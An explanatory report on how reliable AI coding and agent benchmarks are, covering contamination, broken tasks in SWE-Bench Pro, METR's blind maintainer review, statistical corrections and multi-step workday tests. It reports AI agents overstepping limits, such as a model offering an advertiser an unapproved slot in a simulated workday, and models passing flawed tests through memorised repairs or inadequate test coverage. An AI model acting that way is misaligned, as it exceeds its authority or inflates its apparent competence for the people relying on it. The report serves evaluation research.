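To see how widespread this was, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had each task's description, human repair and tests, and it had 15 turns to draw out details, changing its approach as it went. A judge model rated how much new task-specific information each reply contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer itself. All three models reproduced parts of some tasks. GPT-5.2 gave one exact repair from a fragment of the description, Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment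 word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a description and its repair from the task's ID number alone.

This proves exposure but does not show how many points it adds. A model might have memorized a repair that it could have worked out anyway, and another might benefit from something it cannot recite on request. A more direct check is to compare scores on old and new tasks, as with GSM8K. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe how Epoch AI did this with Slay the Spire, a strategy game nearly ten years old that models have learned a lot about, and its sequel, which came out in 2026. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its games in the original and 35% in the sequel. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the figures do not measure the effect of prior knowledge, but they suggest that the model was not relying on it entirely.

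Auditors also have to decide what counts as contamination. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum in mathematics that runs from repeating a published solution to combining known techniques in a new way, as mathematicians often do. The accounting firm would want its agent to know the tax rules from training, but not the ledgers in the test.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

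When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks and more detailed instructions. The same contamination probe had found fewer and milder cases in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete repair. In eight months, the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a similar audit of this benchmark. An automatic filter first used the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests to flag 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed these tasks in two ways. In the first, AI agents repeatedly studied the code, ran tests and examined failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision on whether each task was broken. This gave a count of 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five software engineers reviewed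 each task and formed a view before they saw the AI analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. The true share could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that had passed the filter.

OpenAI sorts the faults into four kinds, which affect scores in different ways:

- *Overly strict tests* cause false fails. In a task from SWE-bench Verified, a user wants a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function named get_annotation, which exists in the human repair but not in the description. A working solution that uses another name fails at once.
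- *Underspecified prompts* also cause false fails. The human repair of one SymPy function fixed three reported problems. The task description covers one of them, but the tests check all three.
- *Low-coverage tests* cause false passes. Dan and colleagues describe a task to add a cache, a temporary store for data, in which the tests cover only what happens when something goes wrong. A reading function that always reports failure and a saving function that does nothing both pass.
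- *Misleading prompts* mostly cause false fails. In another of Dan and colleagues' examples, the instructions say that a function will receive one type of object and the test gives it a different type. An agent that follows the instructions fails, while one that ignores them might pass.

OpenAI had a possible motive for the reversal. Manifund's *Independent audits of AI benchmarks with receipts anyone can re-run*, a fundraising page for an independent auditor, notes that the company recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February, when its own models were ahead, and changed its position in July, when Anthropic's Fable led. But the benchmark's makers, Dan and colleagues, had reason to defend it and still found more faults than OpenAI did, repairing or removing 480 of the 731 tasks. The main defect was in the grading program or test machine for 247 of these tasks, and 21 others had miscellaneous defects.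 The remaining 212 had faults in the instructions or tests. They make up 29% of the benchmark, which is close to OpenAI's estimate.

### What a score of 80.3% can mean

Suppose 30% of the 731 tasks are broken. That leaves about 512 sound tasks and 219 broken ones. A score of 80.3% means that the model passed 587 tasks, but not which ones. If it passed all 219 broken tasks, only 368 of its passes were on sound tasks, a success rate of 72%. If it passed all 512 sound tasks, its success rate there was 100%, and the other 75 passes were on broken tasks. In general, for a score s and a broken share b, success on the sound tasks lies between

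(s − b) / (1 − b) and s / (1 − b)

with a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%.

Sampling error, the uncertainty from having a limited number of tasks, is much smaller. The formula used for SWE-bench Verified gives a standard error of √(0.803 × 0.197 / 731), or about 1.5 percentage points, and a 95% margin of about 3 points either way. A benchmark ten times as large would reduce that margin to less than 1 point, but if 30% of its tasks were still broken, the range would still be 72% to 100%. A launch page that reports only the sampling error therefore leaves out most of the uncertainty.

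Faulty tasks cannot explain the improvement in scores. The success rate on sound tasks was at most 33% when the overall score was 23.3%, and at least 72% at the later score. Contamination or copied solutions could still account for part of the gain. A lead of a few points between two models is much less reliable, because the models may have passed different broken tasks. Anyone who has the results for each task can avoid this problem by counting only passes on the sound tasks.

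The same arithmetic shows that the model must have passed at least 75 of the 219 broken tasks, or about a third. Low-coverage tests can explain only some of the passes on broken tasks. The engineers counted 249 broken tasks, of which the model must have passed at least 105, but they named low coverage as the main fault in only about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark). At least 36 of the passes therefore came on tasks with some other main fault, usually one that should make good work fail.

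A model can pass a task that reviewers have judged broken. It may have guessed what the test required, since programmers tend to make similar choices, and in that case the pass may be deserved. Aggarwal and Hu found a few tasks whose tests require an unstated detail, such as an exact error message, and nearly all the leading agents passed them. The model may instead have remembered the human repair or found it online, which would make the pass weak evidence of skill. It is also possible that the reviewers were too severe. The score does not show which explanation is right, but an auditor can investigate by reading the passed runs and repeating them without internet access.

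Results on the repaired benchmark suggest that the newest models are close to the maximum score. Dan and colleagues measured 99.4% for Claude Opus 5 (95% interval 98.4 to 99.8) and 95.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol with network access closed. These scores are high partly because the repaired tasks state details that agents previously had to guess. To help distinguish the strongest systems, Dan and colleagues also selected 51 hard tasks, on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%. With so few tasks, though, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way.

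### Epoch AI's published reviews

Most people who use a benchmark cannot carry out an audit of this size. In October, Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI would publish benchmark reviews as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. Two weeks later, Mantell and Stewart reported four new verdicts, one "Verified" and three "Flawed". Four other benchmarks had too little information available for a verdict.

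These are too few to estimate how common flawed benchmarks are. The missing information is also a problem because buyers cannot check a score unless the makers release enough about the tasks and grader.

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in its own mathematics benchmark. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reported that 135 problems had been corrected and 12 removed. Mathematicians had written these problems for the benchmark, so even carefully written problems need an audit.

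### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to repair the tasks. Engineers working for Dan and colleagues spent 404 hours on 200 flagged tasks, about two hours each. They added missing requirements to the instructions but did not rewrite the tests to match the instructions, and they generally discarded tasks whose tests were faulty. For each repair, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the human solution wrote a solution from the new instructions. The repair was accepted only if that solution passed the tests.

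Repairs also make old scores obsolete, and the work needed to update them depends on the fault. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, one problem had a faulty grader, so Epoch AI could regrade the stored answers. Another had an incorrect problem statement, so Epoch AI had to rerun the models, which it did only for those that had scored above 10%. Benchmark makers should keep every output, not just the scores, so that they can correct grading errors without rerunning the models.

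Private tasks reduce contamination because the questions and answers stay off the public web, but outsiders cannot check them for faults and have to trust whoever holds them. For example, FrontierMath's problems are unpublished, and OpenAI, whose models it tests, supports the project. Benchmark makers who publish their tasks can put the files behind a password or include a canary string, a distinctive line of text that helps developers find the files and remove them from training data, though this works only if developers do remove them.

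Models are less likely to have seen the answers to new tasks, so some programming benchmarks continually collect new bug reports. However, they still use the original projects' tests, which have the same kinds of fault. Scores from different months are also based on different tasks. Adamczewski and Bloom use 68 mathematical problems that were unsolved in August 2026 and check the proofs with a computer program. No complete solution existed for a model to memorise, though useful partial results may have. At up to $300 per problem, a full run can cost $20,400. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and four other models solved none, so the test could not rank those four. Once someone publishes a solution to a problem, later models may also have seen it.

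OpenAI now favours tasks that experienced developers write specifically as tests. The developers can make the instructions and grader fit each other from the start, but the work is slow. Gabor reports in *Every Benchmark is Broken* that each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, received an average of three hours of human review. At that rate, a benchmark the size of SWE-Bench Pro would need about 2,200 hours for review alone.

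The accounting firm would need 600 hours to review all 200 sets of monthly accounts. If it has only 150 hours, it could review 50 sets and discard the rest. A score of 80% on 50 sound tasks has a margin of about 11 points either way, which gives a plausible range of 22 points. If the firm kept all 200 and 30% were broken, the same score would leave a range of 29 points before accounting for sampling error.

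## Comparing test passes with what experts would accept

A grader can run sound tests on a sound task and still pass work that its users would send back. To measure how often this happens, the tester shows passing outputs to the people who normally decide whether such work is good enough. For open-source code, a project's maintainers decide whether to merge a patch, which adds it to the program, or request changes. At the accounting firm, the partner who signs off each client's accounts makes that decision.

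Reviewers are not perfectly consistent, so the tester also mixes in human work that the organisation accepted in the past. If the partner sends back a fifth of the accounts that the firm signed off last year, she is probably also sending back some of the agent's files that are as good as those accounts.

Reviewers should not know who produced each solution. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) found that maintainers' reasons for rejecting suspected AI work range from build failures to "looks AI to me". The tester therefore removes names and leftover files that would reveal the source. If several models attempted the same task, the tester also spreads their solutions over separate rounds so that the reviewer does not just compare them.

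Blind review hides who stands behind a contribution, which real reviewers care about. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Roy, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that AI authorship alone was not a categorical reason to reject code. Respondents wanted a person who had checked the code, could explain it and would maintain it after it was merged. A blind review estimates the quality of the work, which may differ from the chance that a project would accept it from a stranger.

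Counting real merges takes less work than arranging a blind review, but the results are hard to interpret because projects also reject patches for reasons unrelated to quality, for instance when someone else has already fixed the problem. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports that projects merged 41% of coding agents' fixes for slow code and 80% of those written by people. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, cite research in which only 35.7% of rejected agent contributions reflected a clear failure by the agent.

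### METR's maintainer study

METR applied the blind procedure to SWE-bench Verified in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026). It recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed patches for 95 of the 500 tasks, taken from Epoch AI's runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models' test scores on these tasks were close to their scores on the whole benchmark.

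The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches and 47 of the original human patches. METR uploaded each one to a private copy of the project as it stood at the time. It told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests and that some were written by people, but not which ones. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close the patch was to one they would merge. METR found no sign that they became harsher or more lenient as they saw the same task again.

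The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had merged all of them. On average they rated these patches 90% of the way to mergeable, so maintainers probably rejected many of them over details. METR treats 68% as the most any model could be expected to reach and divides each model's acceptance rate by it. If maintainers would accept a model's work on 34% of tasks, its adjusted score is 50%.

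After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Before it, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply an average test score of about 58% and an acceptance rate of about 23%, or 34% after adjustment. This means maintainers accepted just under 40% of the patches that passed the tests, or 58% after adjustment. METR's summary says roughly half of passing patches would not be merged, which is slightly more than the adjusted figure of 42%.

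The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Each project had only one or two reviewers, so we can't tell whether pytest's larger gap comes from stricter project standards or from a stricter maintainer.

### Reasons for rejection

METR sorted the rejections by their main reason. Some patches did not properly fix the reported problem, and others fixed it but broke something else. These are false passes, which better tests could in principle catch. Most of the remaining patches had poor code quality, meaning they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions.

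The types of failure varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that did not solve the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests passed and fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

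*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a quality problem that tests would miss. A maintainer asks for a new function, LOG_WARNING, that every warning in the program should use. Claude Opus 4.8 sends the first line of a long warning through the new function and prints the other lines the old way. The user sees the same text, but if someone later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line will go there.

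Some evidence suggests that the quality problems behind such objections affect later work. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026), four models, including GPT-5, continued from code written by either agents or people, and overall they did worse when they started from agents' code.

A rejected patch can still be useful. In a smaller study, METR (2025) had its own staff review 15 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Four had passed the tests, but none was ready to merge. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not fully work. The staff estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish a passing patch, whereas the original programmers had averaged 1.3 hours per task over the whole set. In the 2026 study, METR asked maintainers to overlook missing tests because nobody had told the agents to write them. The maintainers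 therefore probably accepted more patches than they would have in an ordinary review.

METR also tried counting a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to mergeable. This reduced the unadjusted gap from 34.9 points to 23.8, so about a third of the gap came from patches that were nearly good enough.

### The weak evidence on trend

Acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference could be due to chance. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

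It isn't clear that acceptance was rising after early 2025. If we predict each model's merge rate from the other four, a flat line does better than a rising one. That is weak evidence of a plateau, because there are only five models, and they mix mid-sized models with a larger one. The evidence for the size of the gap is much stronger than the evidence for whether it is growing or shrinking.

METR also converted both measures into time horizons. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. Both figures are rough, because most tasks in the benchmark take similar amounts of time and METR had to extrapolate beyond them.

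### Good work that fails the tests

In its main results, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked this assumption on 31 failing patches for 27 tasks and found an acceptable patch for only one task, or 3.7%. The patches came from a pilot and a later check, so they were not a random sample. Even with a random sample, one task in 27 would be consistent with a true share as high as 19%.

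The audits of this benchmark found many tests that were too strict, which gives some reason to expect that maintainers would accept more than 3.7% of the attempts that fail. About 42% of the attempts in METR's sample failed the tests. If maintainers would accept 3.7% of those, the adjusted gap shrinks by about 2 points. If they would accept 19%, it shrinks by about 12 points, half of the gap METR found.

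### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

Dividing by 68% allows for reviewers who reject good work, but assumes that they never accept bad work. A more general correction allows for both mistakes. Let q be the share of the reviewed work that is really good, s the share of good work that reviewers accept, and f the share of bad work that they accept. The observed acceptance rate m then has two parts:

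m = s × q + f × (1 − q)

Rearranging gives

q = (m − f) / (s − f)

Suppose maintainers accept 34% of a model's passing patches and 68% of good patches. If they reject every bad patch, 34/68, or 50%, of the passing patches are good, which matches the result of METR's method. If they accept 10% of bad patches, the share that is good falls to (34 − 10)/(68 − 10), or 41%. For the average model in METR's study, whose passing patches maintainers accepted just under 40% of the time, the same change lowers the share from 58% to 51%. METR's adjustment therefore overstates the share of good patches if maintainers accept any bad ones.

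Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to correct disease rates for test errors. In an example from *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026), 5.3% of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV. The test detected 94.1% of infections but gave a positive result for 3.1% of uninfected people, so the corrected rate is 2.4%. Similarly, if an agent rarely produces good work, a small f can account for much of its apparent success.

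The formula also limits f. In the 34% example, f cannot be above 34%, because q would then be negative. If s and f are equal, reviewers accept good and bad work equally often, so their decisions contain no information about quality. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate is unstable even when s and f are only close.

The study's error margins leave out the uncertainty in METR's s. An acceptance rate of 68% on 47 patches has a 95% range of roughly 55% to 81%, which puts the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. The human patches may also be unrepresentative of good work. If some of them were bad by today's standards, maintainers were right to reject them, and s for good work is above 68%. If maintainers accepted some patches because they recognised them from their own project's history, s for unfamiliar good work is lower.

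### Estimating how often reviewers accept bad work

The most direct way to estimate f is to plant work with known faults among the outputs. The faults need to be about as hard to spot as the agent's own. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a study of fault detection in industrial machines, had people review vibration recordings. In a blind test of hard cases, they wrongly reported a fault 57.9% of the time, but the study assumes a rate of only 5% to 10% for recordings that are easy to tell apart. METR's 31 failing patches suggest that f was low for work bad enough to fail tests, but they are weaker evidence about subtle faults that tests miss.

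Another way is to follow accepted work and measure the share b that turns out to be bad, which gives q = m × (1 − b) / s. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed 4,505 merged agent contributions from 2025 and found that 4.5% needed a confirmed fix within 30 days. The odds of needing one were 1.62 times those for human contributions to the same projects. *Merged, Not Measured* tested 30 merged agent fixes for slow code and found that 9 gave no significant improvement or made the program slower.

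If m is 34% and s is 68%, a b of 4.5% gives q = 48% and f = 3%, while a b of 30% gives q = 35% and f = 16%. These figures show only a plausible range, because neither value of b comes from METR's maintainers and many agent contributions get no recorded human review. A tester with no direct evidence can report q for several values of f, as Edwards and colleagues suggest.

Suppose the accounting firm's agent passes the automatic check on 80% of its files. The firm gives its partners 60 of the passing files, 40 sets of accounts that it has signed off before, and 20 sets in which an accountant has hidden a realistic mistake. The partners accept 36 of the agent's files (60%), 34 of the old accounts (85%) and 2 of the faulty ones (10%). The share of passing files that are good is then

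(0.60 − 0.10) / (0.85 − 0.10) = 67%

About 53% of all the files would be both passing and good, compared with the test score of 80%. But these are small samples. With n files in each group, the standard error of q is

√[m(1 − m)/n₁ + q² × s(1 − s)/n₂ + (1 − q)² × f(1 − f)/n₃] / (s − f)

where n₁ is 60, n₂ is 40 and n₃ is 20. It comes to about 10 points, so the 67% has a range of roughly 47% to 87%. About two-thirds of the variance comes from the 60 agent files, so the firm would gain most by having the partners review more of those.

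*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same correction when an AI model does the judging. It recommends starting with a pilot of about ten good and ten bad examples, then adding more of whichever kind contributes most to the uncertainty. The firm could decide how many old accounts and how many faulty ones to use in the same way.

### Limits of the study

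METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after a maintainer comments on it. METR expects better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. A tester could check this by giving the agent the project's style guide, allowing one round of comments and repeating the blind review.

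Unlike in a real review, the maintainers also did not see the results of automatic checks on the pull requests, because METR could not run these on old versions of the projects. Some maintainers may have missed breakages that the checks would have caught, and others may have been more cautious without them. The study covers only one benchmark and one scaffold, and its newest model dates from September 2025.

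### Evidence from 2026 models

Later studies cover newer models but do not repeat METR's blind review. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compares the same developers' work with and without access to Claude Fable 5, which was suspended for 19 days under a US export directive. During the suspension, most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. The share of their pull requests merged within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available (95% interval −1.4 to 4.3). Merge rates also did not rise significantly after five other model upgrades.

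These results are weak evidence of whether METR's gap has closed. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the author did 95% of the merges, and 90% of the pull requests had no approval from anyone else. A merge therefore usually meant the developer was satisfied with the work. Before the upgrades, developers already merged about 95% of their pull requests within a week, which left little room for improvement.

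Some benchmark makers now ask maintainers to write down their standards in advance. For FrontierCode, maintainers of open-source projects spent more than 40 hours on each task and divided their criteria into blockers, which a patch must meet to be merged, and less important quality criteria. Tests and AI models check each patch against these criteria. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and other patches earn points for each criterion they meet. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%.

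*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) takes a similar approach with 100 tasks by practising engineers. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Both benchmarks use deliberately hard tasks and give partial credit, so their scores don't measure the share of ordinary patches that a maintainer would merge, but they suggest that the best models still often miss requirements that maintainers care about. Lamb (2026), a maintainer of the database project DataFusion, writes in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that he still gets a lot of AI code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem, or one that nobody has.

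Written criteria make it easy to test each new model, but they can miss a fault that no maintainer thought of. Pigott includes lazy and deliberately deceptive patches with nearly half of the tasks to check that the grader classifies them correctly. Benchmark developers could also periodically give maintainers a blind sample of new patches and compare their decisions with the grader's.

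## Testing long work with many steps

Most tasks in SWE-bench Verified take an experienced engineer less than an hour. Closing a client's accounts for the year involves dozens of tasks of that length, many of which depend on earlier ones. An agent can do well on each task and still fail at the whole job most of the time.

### How errors compound

If an agent gets each of a job's N steps right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and a single wrong step ruins the job, it completes the job with probability p^N. At 95% per step, it completes a 20-step job only 36% of the time.

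Now let the agent, or a person checking its work, catch and repair a share r of the errors before they do any harm. The success rate becomes

[1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]^N

If an agent makes an error on 5% of steps but repairs 80% of those errors, only 1% of steps leave an error behind, and success over 20 steps rises to 82%. Without repairs, the agent would have to cut its error rate to 1% to get the same result.

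Short tests can also hide progress on long work. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same assumptions to work out how many steps H a job can have before the success rate falls to a chosen level s:

H = ln s / ln p

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing a 69-step job. At 99.5%, it has an even chance of completing 138 steps. That half-point gain doubles the length of job the agent can manage, but it would be easy to dismiss as chance on a test of single steps.

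### Where the model goes wrong

Steps in real work are not independent, so the true success rate can be higher or lower than p^N. Suppose half of the accounting firm's clients keep tidy records, and the agent gets every step right for them. The other half keep messy records, and it gets 90% of steps right for them. The average is still 95% per step. But the agent gets all 20 steps right for every client with tidy records and for 12% of those with messy records, so its overall success rate is 56%, compared with 36% if the steps were independent.

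Mistakes that cause further mistakes have the opposite effect. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) cites ChainSWE, a set of 304 bugs arranged in 100 chains. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from correct code, but only 36.5% when they had to continue from their own earlier changes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that, in general, a low success rate after a mistake might only mean that the job was hard to begin with. Other researchers ruled this out by keeping the question the same and changing only how many of the model's earlier answers were wrong. Models were more accurate when fewer of those answers were wrong.

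A repair rate of 80% is probably optimistic for an agent working alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an analysis of 2,518 recorded runs in which agents rarely caught their own errors. Adding a second model to check the work may not help much. In *CoworkerBench*, a test of simulated office workdays, Barres, Mekala and colleagues (2026) asked five models to grade runs without the list of checks for each task. Four of the models missed more than half of the failed runs. The accounting firm can estimate r for its own agent by putting a wrong figure into an early step of 50 jobs and counting how often the agent corrects it before the end.

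The model also treats all errors as equally bad. A misspelled supplier name takes a minute to fix, but paying an invoice twice may cost thousands. Some work is also useful despite errors. If the agent lists 200 possible duplicate payments and ten of them are wrong, the accountant who checks the list still saves time, so the whole list shouldn't count as a failure. For work like this, the tester should add up the time and money lost to errors instead of counting perfect jobs.

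### Finding the cause of a low score

An agent that succeeds at 80% of repairs will complete four independent repairs only 41% of the time, so a low score on a long task does not prove that the agent has particular difficulty with length. *Benchmarking the Residual* separates this compounding from two other causes of low scores. Long tasks may contain harder stages, and the agent's earlier actions may make later stages harder.

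To tell these apart, the tester splits the job into stages and runs the agent on each one from a correct starting point. Suppose the firm's agent imports bank statements correctly for 95% of clients, matches payments for 90%, traces missing receipts for 90% and writes the report for 85%. Multiplying these rates gives about 65%. If the agent completes the whole job for only 45% of clients, the 20-point gap most likely comes from mistakes carried forward between stages. A much lower rate on one stage would suggest that the stage itself is hard.

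Multiplying the stage results gives only a rough estimate. If the agent's failures cluster on the same messy clients, it should complete more than 65% of whole jobs, so mistakes carried forward must be lowering its completion rate by more than 20 points. With several runs per client, the firm can avoid this problem by multiplying the stage results for each client and then averaging across clients.

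### Partial credit and full completion

Graders usually score a long task against a list of criteria. The tester can report either the average share of criteria the agent met or the share of tasks on which it met all of them, and these figures can be far apart. On the November 2026 leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a benchmark of professional projects, Gemini 4 Carbon has an average score of 77.4% but fully completes only 45.9% of the tasks. Xuan (2026) reports a wider gap in *SWE-CoWork*, where the two leading models passed about 63% of the tests for new behaviour but completed fewer than 8% of the 101 software assignments.

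Readers often can't tell whether a reported figure is an average score or a pass rate. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra lists 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam without naming the measure. The archived leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* gives the model an average score of 59.3% and a pass rate of 34.2%, so the launch figure evidently includes partial credit. The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. On the newer leaderboard, GPT-5.6 Sol completes slightly more tasks than MiniMax M3.1 Flash (30.3% against 29.5%), but its average score is more than ten points lower.

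Full completion is the right measure for a claim that an agent can finish work unaided, but the completion rate depends heavily on how many criteria the benchmark's makers wrote for each task. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses an average of 35.6 criteria per task for work that professionals say they would like to delegate. An agent that met each criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all of them on only 16% of such tasks. If each task had ten criteria, the same agent would meet all of them on 60% of tasks. Completion rates on different benchmarks are therefore not comparable.

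Partial credit has a different weakness, which is that an agent can earn most of the points without producing usable work. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) mostly avoids this by setting a condition that the work must meet before it earns any points. For example, instructions for a cutting machine score zero if the tool would collide with something, and otherwise earn points for accuracy. Li and colleagues group their criteria into chains and award points only for a complete chain, so an agent gets no credit for a correct figure that it reached through a wrong inference.

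Reporting both measures is usually best. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) reports both, and counts a task as passed if the agent earns at least 95% of the available credit. The accounting firm could use partial credit to see whether a new agent is improving, and full completion to decide whether to hand over the work. Any ledger that doesn't balance would score zero.

### The end state and the path

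A grader that checks only the end state compares the final files or database with what they should contain. This lets the agent choose how to do the task, but it misses harm done in the process. In one of the simulated workdays that Barres and colleagues describe, GPT-6.2 Astra plays a television programming director who has to move a local show. It updates the listings correctly and informs its colleagues, but it also offers an advertiser a replacement slot that the sales manager has not approved. It later tells the advertiser that no date is confirmed, after the advertiser has already received the offer.

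Checking every step would be too strict, just as programming tests are too strict when they accept only one repair. Barres and colleagues therefore check specific actions. About 29% of their 566 checks concern something the agent must not do, such as sharing something told in confidence. For each check, they have to identify where the agent could have learned what was expected. A workday done correctly has to pass every check, and deliberately bad ones, about seven per task, have to fail the checks written for them. A firm can apply the same procedure to its own rules, for example by writing a run in which the agent files a tax return without the partner's approval and confirming that the grader rejects it.

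These checks revealed a weakness that grading only the quality of the finished work would have missed. Across eleven models, agents passed 92.8% of the checks on purely technical skill but only 61.3% of those on discretion and fairness. Giving the models more time to reason cut failures to act by 30%, but cut failures to hold back by only 10%.

### One run and several

An agent may succeed at a task on Monday and fail at it on Tuesday. Testers use two measures for this. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If n runs of a task include c successes, the usual estimates are

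pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n.

Suppose the firm's agent closes a client's accounts correctly in 6 of 8 runs, and k is 3. There are 56 ways to choose three of the eight runs. Only two runs failed, so every choice includes at least one success, and the estimate of pass@3 is 100%. Twenty of the 56 choices contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 20/56, or 36%. Cubing the 75% success rate would give 42%, but this method overstates pass^3 on average when there are few runs. Even with a pass@3 estimate of 100%, the agent could still fail three times in a row. If its true success rate is 75%, this happens about 1.6% of the time.

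For a whole benchmark, the tester calculates these figures for each task and then averages them. The averages show whether failures are spread evenly across tasks. The best agent that Barres and colleagues tested, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 68.2% of tasks on a single run, 84.0% at least once in three runs, and 50.0% all three times. If it had a 68.2% chance of passing each task, the last two figures would be about 97% and 32%. So it must pass some tasks reliably and fail others almost every time. An employer can find out which tasks it passes reliably and delegate only those.

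Pass@k suits work where someone can easily recognise a success, such as a mathematical proof that a computer can check. It also suits some safety tests, because an attacker may need to succeed only once. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra worked out the core logic of compiled programs in 88.0% of tasks with one attempt and in 99.2% within four attempts. Pass^k suits an agent that sends real emails and makes real payments as it works, because its user can't discard the bad runs.

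### What the tests leave out

In February 2026, Brand and Burnham compared three benchmarks of paid work: GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents. All three use a single fixed prompt and largely self-contained tasks, and GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give the agent only the files it needs. None of the three connects a task to a company's policies, processes or strategy. Their data also leaves out confidential details, which may make the data simpler. Microsoft's *CORPGEN advances AI agents for real work* adds that developers test models one task at a time, whereas office workers often have dozens under way.

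Most of what is missing can be put back if the tester has access to real files:

| Left out | At the accounting firm | How to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear goals | A client asks for "the numbers for the bank" | Use the original message and let the agent ask questions |
| Scattered, conflicting files | Two copies of an invoice have different totals | Keep the whole client folder, including drafts and duplicates |
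| Changing instructions | The client sells a van halfway through the work | Send the news when the agent is partway through |
| Company rules | A partner must approve large write-offs | Supply the handbook and fail any run that breaks it |
| Handovers | An accountant leaves a half-finished file | Start from the unfinished file and the notes left with it |
| Feedback | The partner returns the report with comments | Allow a fixed number of review rounds and grade each version |

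Each addition makes grading harder. For instance, if agents can ask questions, two agents may end up with different information, and the tester has to decide in advance whether failing to ask counts as a fault.

### Newer tests of long work

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) restores some of the clutter of real work. Its 480 tasks come from investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers. In one, the agent has to model what a company would pay shareholders if it became a real estate investment trust, working from a folder that also contains documents about unrelated companies. Experts took about two hours per task. The best score was 24.0% at launch in January 2026, and Brand and Burnham recorded 30% a month later. The tasks are grouped into 33 simulated workplaces, but *WorkWorlds* (2026) points out that each represents a project, not a company. The agent's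 access to files isn't limited by date, and everyone can see the same files.

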